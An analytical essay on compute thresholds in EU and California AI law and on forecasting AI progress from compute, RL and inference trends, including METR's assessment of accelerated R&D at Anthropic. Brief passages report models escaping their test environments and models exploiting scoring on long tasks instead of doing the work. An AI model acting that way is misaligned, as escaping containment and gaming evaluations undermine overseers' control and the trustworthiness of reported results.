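The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that the one-third rule covers modifiers only in exceptional circumstances, and in its guidelines that the rule is primarily forward-looking. The rule would cover a case like Cursor's Composer 1.5, whose post-training took more compute than its base model's pretraining. But the rule is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. The RL that made R1-Zero so much better at mathematics probably took well under 1% of pretraining compute, so another company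 could have done the same work and stayed far below the one-third threshold.

### A model that no count catches

Pretraining a hypothetical model with 20 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold and about a twentieth of California's. A typical user lets the model write 10,000 tokens per task, while another uses 10 million by having it make many attempts and check them.

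The more cautious exchange rate in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* treats ten times more inference as equivalent to about three times more pretraining. A thousandfold increase in inference would then be equivalent to 27 times more pretraining, as if the developer had pretrained the model with 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That rate won't hold for every task, but it is most plausible where answers are easy to check. This includes some hacking tasks, since a program can often test whether an attack worked, and hacking is among the risks that worry regulators.

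Adding inference to the legal total wouldn't solve this. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a task with 10 million tokens takes 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so a million such tasks would add only 4 × 10^23, and the model would still be far below the EU's line. But a popular chatbot built on the same model would cross it after about 130 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, without becoming more capable. A cumulative count would mostly measure popularity. The relevant quantity is compute per task, which the user chooses after the model is released.

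Toby Ord, who wrote the Forethought essay, argues that inference scaling undermines governance by training compute thresholds. A threshold is useful if models below it stay below some level of capability, but they may not if users can raise a model's performance later by using more inference compute. He distinguishes this from inference during training, where a developer uses long reasoning to produce better training data. The EU's count handles the second kind fairly well, since it includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data and probably rollouts.

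Ord also sees some benefits for governance. If the most capable systems need a lot of inference, their owners can run fewer copies at once, and anyone who steals the weights still needs the chips to run them. These benefits may not last long, because a given level of capability gets much cheaper every year. A model that is harmless at release because dangerous uses cost too much could become a concern two years later without any further training.

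In the EU, the Commission can still designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include parameters, training data, training compute, benchmark results, autonomy and the tools a model can use. The last three mean the Commission could take account of what a model does with a lot of inference compute. California's law gives regulators no comparable power over individual models.

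A model can be designated only after someone notices it. The European Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By November the panel's members were helping to draft questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. Those companies already receive a lot of attention. A small open model that becomes dangerous with the right software and 10 million tokens per task would be harder to spot.

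### How many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP?

While critics of compute thresholds worry about the models they miss, governments also worry about how many they catch. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold, with these medians and 90% intervals:

| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
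| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |

They first estimated the total compute in use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the growth they found in past training runs (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of the training compute. Their simulations drew models at random until the training compute ran out, and the largest run used between 5% and 50% of it.

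The method's median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25, close to Epoch AI's count of 24. But the intervals reflect only uncertainty about the method's inputs, not gaps in the underlying database, which covers only notable models. Kumar and Manning therefore consider their medians more likely to be too low than too high. The number of models with legal duties will also differ from the number above the threshold, because some developers never offer their models in the EU and companies that modify a model can acquire duties of their own.

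Since the forecast came out, some training runs have been smaller than the old trend implied, probably including those of GPT-5 and most Claude models of 2026. This should lower the number of models above 10^26 FLOP but could raise the number above 10^25. A developer with 10^27 FLOP for training could make five models of 2 × 10^26 or fifty of 2 × 10^25. The fifty smaller models would all exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 but not California's threshold of 10^26.

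A shift of compute away from training would reduce both numbers. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took less than 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, well below the 40% of all compute that Kumar and Manning assumed. The forecast still matched the actual count that year, so its starting point was evidently about right. But if developers keep moving compute into experiments and serving customers, and the share for released models falls faster than the assumed drop from 40% to 30%, the forecast for 2028 will be too high.

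### Pressure to move the thresholds

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. *Article 51* requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

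LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The EU amended the AI Act in July. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and simpler paperwork for smaller companies, but doesn't mention the compute threshold. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for the most advanced models.

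In the United States, Anthropic is pushing for a lower compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks has warned that this could raise costs.

### Is a first filter good enough?

Heim and Koessler defend a compute threshold as a first filter for picking out, with little effort, models that need closer examination. They argue that the precautions a developer must take should then depend on tests of what the model can do. Catching a harmless model isn't very serious in their view, because the developer only has to report it and run some tests.

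The EU's threshold is more than a filter of this kind, because crossing it brings the full set of duties at once. A developer can use benchmark results to argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safety measures to escape classification. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the reliance on a single number as a departure from the Act's original technological neutrality. The revoked American order, which mainly required reports, was closer to what Heim and Koessler had in mind.

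Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon select the wrong models. Better data, post-training and inference techniques all improve models without much more training compute, and small models regularly outperform much larger ones released a year or two earlier. She recommended thresholds that are adjusted to the models being released, combined with other measures of risk.

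Her criticism weakens the filter defence most when the filter misses a capable model. Tests can correct a false alarm, but nobody has to test a model that never crosses the threshold. This has already happened at 10^26. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, fall below that threshold, so SB 53 doesn't require a report on each of them. The law still applies to Anthropic as a company if it has trained one model above 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov suspects. But it wouldn't apply at all to a developer that stayed at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run, which Kaplan thinks may be possible.

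The defence is stronger for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Nesov's revised estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models, 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, is below California's threshold but about seven times the EU's. The EU's threshold probably still covers most of the strongest models, although better methods let developers do more with 10^25 FLOP every year.

A threshold that moves with the largest run would keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that a median of 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest run. But the largest run no longer reliably indicates which model is best. With Grok 4 as the largest run, at 5 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a model trained with 7.3 × 10^25 would be covered. If one company then trained a model with 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26, and a similar new model trained with 7.3 × 10^25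 would not be covered, however capable it was.

Kumar and Manning say governments could cope with the growing number of models either by placing lighter duties on less risky models and adding staff, or by narrowing the scope of the rules. Lighter duties fit the idea of a first filter much better. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would spare many developers, but it would also exempt most of the Claude models that California's threshold already misses.

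## What happens to forecasts that extrapolate compute trends?

A forecaster can extend a trend in capability scores directly or predict the scores from growth in compute. Extending the trend has worked well since late 2024. Forecasting from compute has become harder because reinforcement learning (RL), longer answers and better methods have raised scores by amounts that growth in training compute doesn't predict.

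### From compute to capability

Compute-based forecasts usually have two inputs, growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying them gives growth in effective compute. The forecaster then assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to a capability score. Ho and colleagues write the relationship as

C = k · ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F is training FLOP, k is how much compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor e, the score rises by k · (ln g + ln e) a year.

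The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. Frontier scores rose by about 0.55 a year, on a scale where GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Better methods contributed about 0.30 of this, equivalent to cutting the compute needed for a given score to a sixth each year. The remaining 0.25 came from compute, which grew about 4.5-fold a year.

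RL and inference have no terms in this equation, so their effects mostly end up in b. o1 scores 2.28, which is 0.51 more than GPT-4o, or nearly a year of progress. By the formula, GPT-4o would have needed 21 times as much training compute to match o1. But if Epoch AI's guess is right, o1's reasoning training added less than a tenth to GPT-4o's compute, so almost the whole gain counts as better methods in the formula. Even using as much compute for RL as for pretraining only doubles F, which should add 0.12.

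Past efficiency gains are a risky basis for forecasts. Some of the gain came from teaching models to reason at length, which was a one-time step, and some came from raising RL compute from almost nothing, which can't continue at the same rate. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models spread so quickly. A line fitted through the years of that spread could overestimate later progress.

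### When RL compute catches up

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would soon have to grow more slowly. It had increased tenfold in the four months from o1 to o3, while total training compute at the frontier grew about fourfold a year. RL compute is part of total training compute, so it can't keep growing faster than the total.

At tenfold every four months, RL compute grows 1,000-fold a year. The frontier grows fourfold, so the gap narrows by a factor of 250 a year. If RL starts at 1% of the frontier, it catches up in ln 100 / ln 250 = 0.83 years, or about ten months. Other assumptions give these times, in months:

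| RL's starting share of frontier compute | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1% | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 14 | 20 | 27 |

Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up by 2026 if it had started near DeepSeek-R1's level, then estimated at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 0.6% of a 10^26 FLOP frontier run. The batch sizes that DeepSeek later published imply that R1 used roughly a hundredth of the estimated RL compute. Starting from the corrected figure would delay the date by only about ten months, to early 2027. The forecast is therefore fairly robust to errors in the starting point, as long as RL compute grew as fast as Epoch AI assumed.

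Once RL compute has caught up, its next tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four. Epoch AI wrote that progress in reasoning models "may slow down" as a result. It also thought RL might stall earlier for lack of suitable training problems. But progress could remain fast if past gains came mostly from better data and algorithms.

The forecast's prediction about compute has come true for at least some developers. According to xAI, Grok 4 reached the point of using as much compute for RL as for pretraining in July 2025, two months after the forecast. Epoch AI was cautious about this claim, and its estimate of Grok 4's total compute is consistent with RL having used anywhere from a tenth as much as pretraining to the same amount. In early 2026, Cursor's Composer 1.5 used more compute for RL than for pretraining. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published no comparable figures, so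 outsiders can't tell whether their RL compute has caught up.

The slowdown in capabilities had not appeared by the autumn of 2026. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, a rate of 14.8 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, at 14.9 points a year. Extending the trend to mid-November gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 is close to the centre, and the record of 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 set that month is at the top edge. (The November scores use Epoch AI's new statistical method.)

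Steady overall progress doesn't prove that gains from RL compute stayed steady. They may have shrunk while other gains grew, and OpenAI's pretraining loss did begin to fall steeply in 2026. Epoch AI was probably right about the limit on RL compute, but a forecaster who used that limit to predict slower overall progress would have been wrong so far.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI dates the earlier speed-up in the ECI to April 2024. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it selected the 17 that set a new record and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. The best fit rose by 8.3 points a year before the lines met and 15.5 points a year afterwards. That is 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration. The 90% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. When Epoch AI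 resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines did better than a single line in 80 to 90% of the samples, depending on the penalty for extra complexity.

Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, with a ratio of 1.95. But when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A detected break is therefore a reason to investigate, but not strong evidence of acceleration on its own.

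METR's time horizon gives some evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. METR's own fit shows a larger change. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. Scores for individual models listed by the newsletter Understanding AI show a similar change. The horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 40 minutes for o1 in 21 months, and then to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in the next 14 months.

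The break in the ECI comes five months before o1-preview, which is odd if reasoning models caused it. One explanation is that the fit requires the two lines to meet. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, and a line that can't jump has to start climbing early. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and let them start at different heights. The reasoning line starts almost 5 points higher and rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the other line.

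But progress among models without reasoning also seems to have sped up. In the same data, their best score rose 2.6 points in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 8.8 points in the less than ten months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. There are few models here and their scores have wide error bars, but reasoning may not account for the whole acceleration. Developers were improving data and post-training for all their models at the time.

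Long forecasts depend on the shape of the acceleration. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each one predicted later data. Separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models did best on three of its four measures, but some curves that bend upwards did almost as well. A straight line and a hyperbola can fit two years of scores about equally well but give very different forecasts for 2029. All three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and RL works best, so forecasts based on them may overestimate progress in other kinds of work.

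### Why did Anthropic speed up?

A second acceleration, at Anthropic, has had a greater effect on forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

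The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal index, AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

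METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, AI would have contributed about 0.8 of the extra unit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

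The measured speed-up depends heavily on where one places the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reproduces the company's earlier estimates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, the next Opus model, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate is higher because Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6 and came only two months later. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, so part of the acceleration could come from a one-time increase in model size.

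Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this reading defensible for public models but thinks the unreleased models in METR's chart rule it out. LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted the same chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterward. When the smaller Sonnet models were left out, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it. So a one-time increase in model size may explain some of METR's estimate, but probably not all of it.

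The rival explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that large-scale RL for reasoning sped up OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic about a year later. Each company took the lead after its own acceleration, so its trend became the frontier's trend. The frontier's speed did not double in 2024 and again in 2025, since it is not now moving four times as fast as it did at first. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's either.

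Epoch AI's public scores broadly fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's best score shows no comparable second break. It rose by 13.4 points in the eleven months up to GPT-5 and by 11.7 in the year after. GPT-6 Astra then added about 7 points, but even including that gain, OpenAI's pace since GPT-5 is only about a fifth faster than before. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on AI, so if AI assistance alone could double the rate of progress, one might expect a clearer acceleration at OpenAI.

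A change of leader can make an industry appear to accelerate even if every company grows at a steady rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases.

The main problem for nostalgebraist's explanation is timing, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its scores accelerated. Anthropic may have needed that long to build enough good training tasks. METR's finding about compute is also a problem for this explanation, because METR saw figures for RL as well as pretraining. But Anthropic could have got more from RL by improving its tasks and methods, without increasing compute faster. METR says that factors other than AI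 probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. RL may therefore have started the acceleration, with AI assistance becoming more important later.

The two explanations imply different forecasts. If Anthropic is going through what OpenAI did, its scores should keep rising at roughly the new rate, as OpenAI's did for two years afterward. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models speed up the work on their successors and the rate should keep increasing. Another year of scores from both companies would help distinguish the explanations, though a shortage of hard benchmarks could hide further acceleration.

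Some forecasters already expect the increase. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz calculates that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier LessWrong post, predicted that AI would roughly double the speed of companies' research only when models reached six-month time horizons, in early 2028 if horizons kept growing tenfold a year. If METR is roughly right about Anthropic, a speedup close to that happened more than a year earlier.

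### Can efficiency make up for slower compute growth?

Toby Ord expects compute to contribute less to progress from now on. He estimated that by October 2025 developers had scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. At fourfold growth a year, another millionfold increase would take ten years. Developers can still use more inference compute, but then users pay more for every answer. On this view, the gains from 2024 to 2026 were unusually cheap, and forecasters shouldn't extrapolate from them.

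Others expect better methods to sustain progress. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency improves sixfold a year, but the estimate is fivefold from the original Llama models, fourfold from Llama 2 and twentyfold from Llama 3.1. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) assumed threefold a year and projected a total improvement of about 27 times over the three years to the end of 2026. At sixfold a year, the total would be 216 times.

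Forecasts of what happens when compute slows are less sensitive to this than one might expect. Whatever the true efficiency rate, it has to combine with 4.5-fold compute growth to produce the progress already observed. In the formula, the share of progress that remains if compute stops growing is ln e / (ln g + ln e):

| Efficiency gain a year | Progress if compute growth slows to twofold a year | Progress if compute stops growing |
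|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 69% of the current rate | 42% |
| 6-fold | 75% | 54% |
| 20-fold | 82% | 67% |

With a sixfold efficiency gain, the ECI would still rise by about 8 points a year if training compute stopped growing, roughly its rate before reasoning models. Progress would slow by only about half, provided that efficiency kept improving at the same rate.

That condition may well fail, because some improvements save more compute the larger the training run, so developers benefit from them fully only if runs keep growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an accounting that explains a 6,930-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023. Changes that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6, or 9% a year, for everything else. If this pattern still holds, freezing the size of training runs would also stop most of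 the efficiency gains, and the last column of the table would be much too optimistic. Developers also need compute to test new methods, so a shortage would slow research even if they kept their final runs the same size.

The evidence from before 2024 has little bearing on RL, however, and more recent estimates come from prices. The same paper uses an estimate that algorithms cut the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond with open models by 3.22-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75), after allowing for cheaper hardware. This measures how quickly cheap models catch up with a known level of ability, often by learning from stronger models' outputs. Forecasts of the frontier depend instead on how quickly developers can pass the best existing score, with no stronger model to learn from. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for a related reason, since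 some of the compute behind a distilled model went into its teacher.

AI assistance could offset a compute slowdown by making each experiment more useful, or by finding better methods with fewer experiments. In forecasting models that include this effect, efficiency growth depends on how capable AI already is, so progress feeds back on itself. These models need an estimate of how much AI currently speeds up research. METR's figure is the best available from outside a company, but it is rough. METR would not be surprised if the true rate of progress at Anthropic were 1.3 or 3 times the historical rate. The feedback hardly changes a two-year forecast at 1.3 but dominates it at 3.

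### A trend needs a fixed budget

Even a perfectly measured trend in capability is ambiguous if evaluators allow newer models more inference compute. Suppose a model in 2025 has a time horizon of one hour with a budget of 1 million tokens per task, and its successor a year later has a horizon of four hours with 10 million tokens. The horizon appears to have doubled every six months. But if the older model would have reached two hours with 10 million tokens, the better model accounts for only one of the two doublings, and the horizon at a fixed budget doubled once in the year.

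The six-month figure correctly describes what people could do with the best model if they raised the token budget tenfold every year. Over three years, that would take the budget from 1 million tokens to 1 billion, which few users would pay for unless tokens became much cheaper. The twelve-month figure describes what people could do with a fixed token budget. Forecasters should state which figure they extrapolate.

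Effort settings on real models cause a similar problem. In the data that Epoch AI compiled, METR's horizons are 39 minutes for o1 and 91 minutes for o3, both at medium effort, but the ECI scores for both models are for high effort. The "medium" setting also doesn't specify a fixed amount of compute, so o3 may have used more or fewer tokens than o1. Without the token counts, we can't tell how much of the rise in horizon would have occurred at an equal budget.

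A low fixed budget would hide some progress, because newer models can often make better use of a large one. WeirdML V2, the benchmark that allows only five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration, which could mean that progress at a fixed budget was steadier than the headline trends suggest. But Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, enough to detect only a large change.

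Long tasks make the problem worse. According to Metavert, METR now estimates some models' horizons at 16 hours or more without giving an exact figure. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. Long tasks also need many more tokens, so a change in the token limit can look like a change in the trend.

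Public scores are an especially poor guide to how much models can help with AI research. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, loosely guesses that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. The companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. A forecast of how much AI will speed up research needs scores for those models when they run with as much compute as the companies use.
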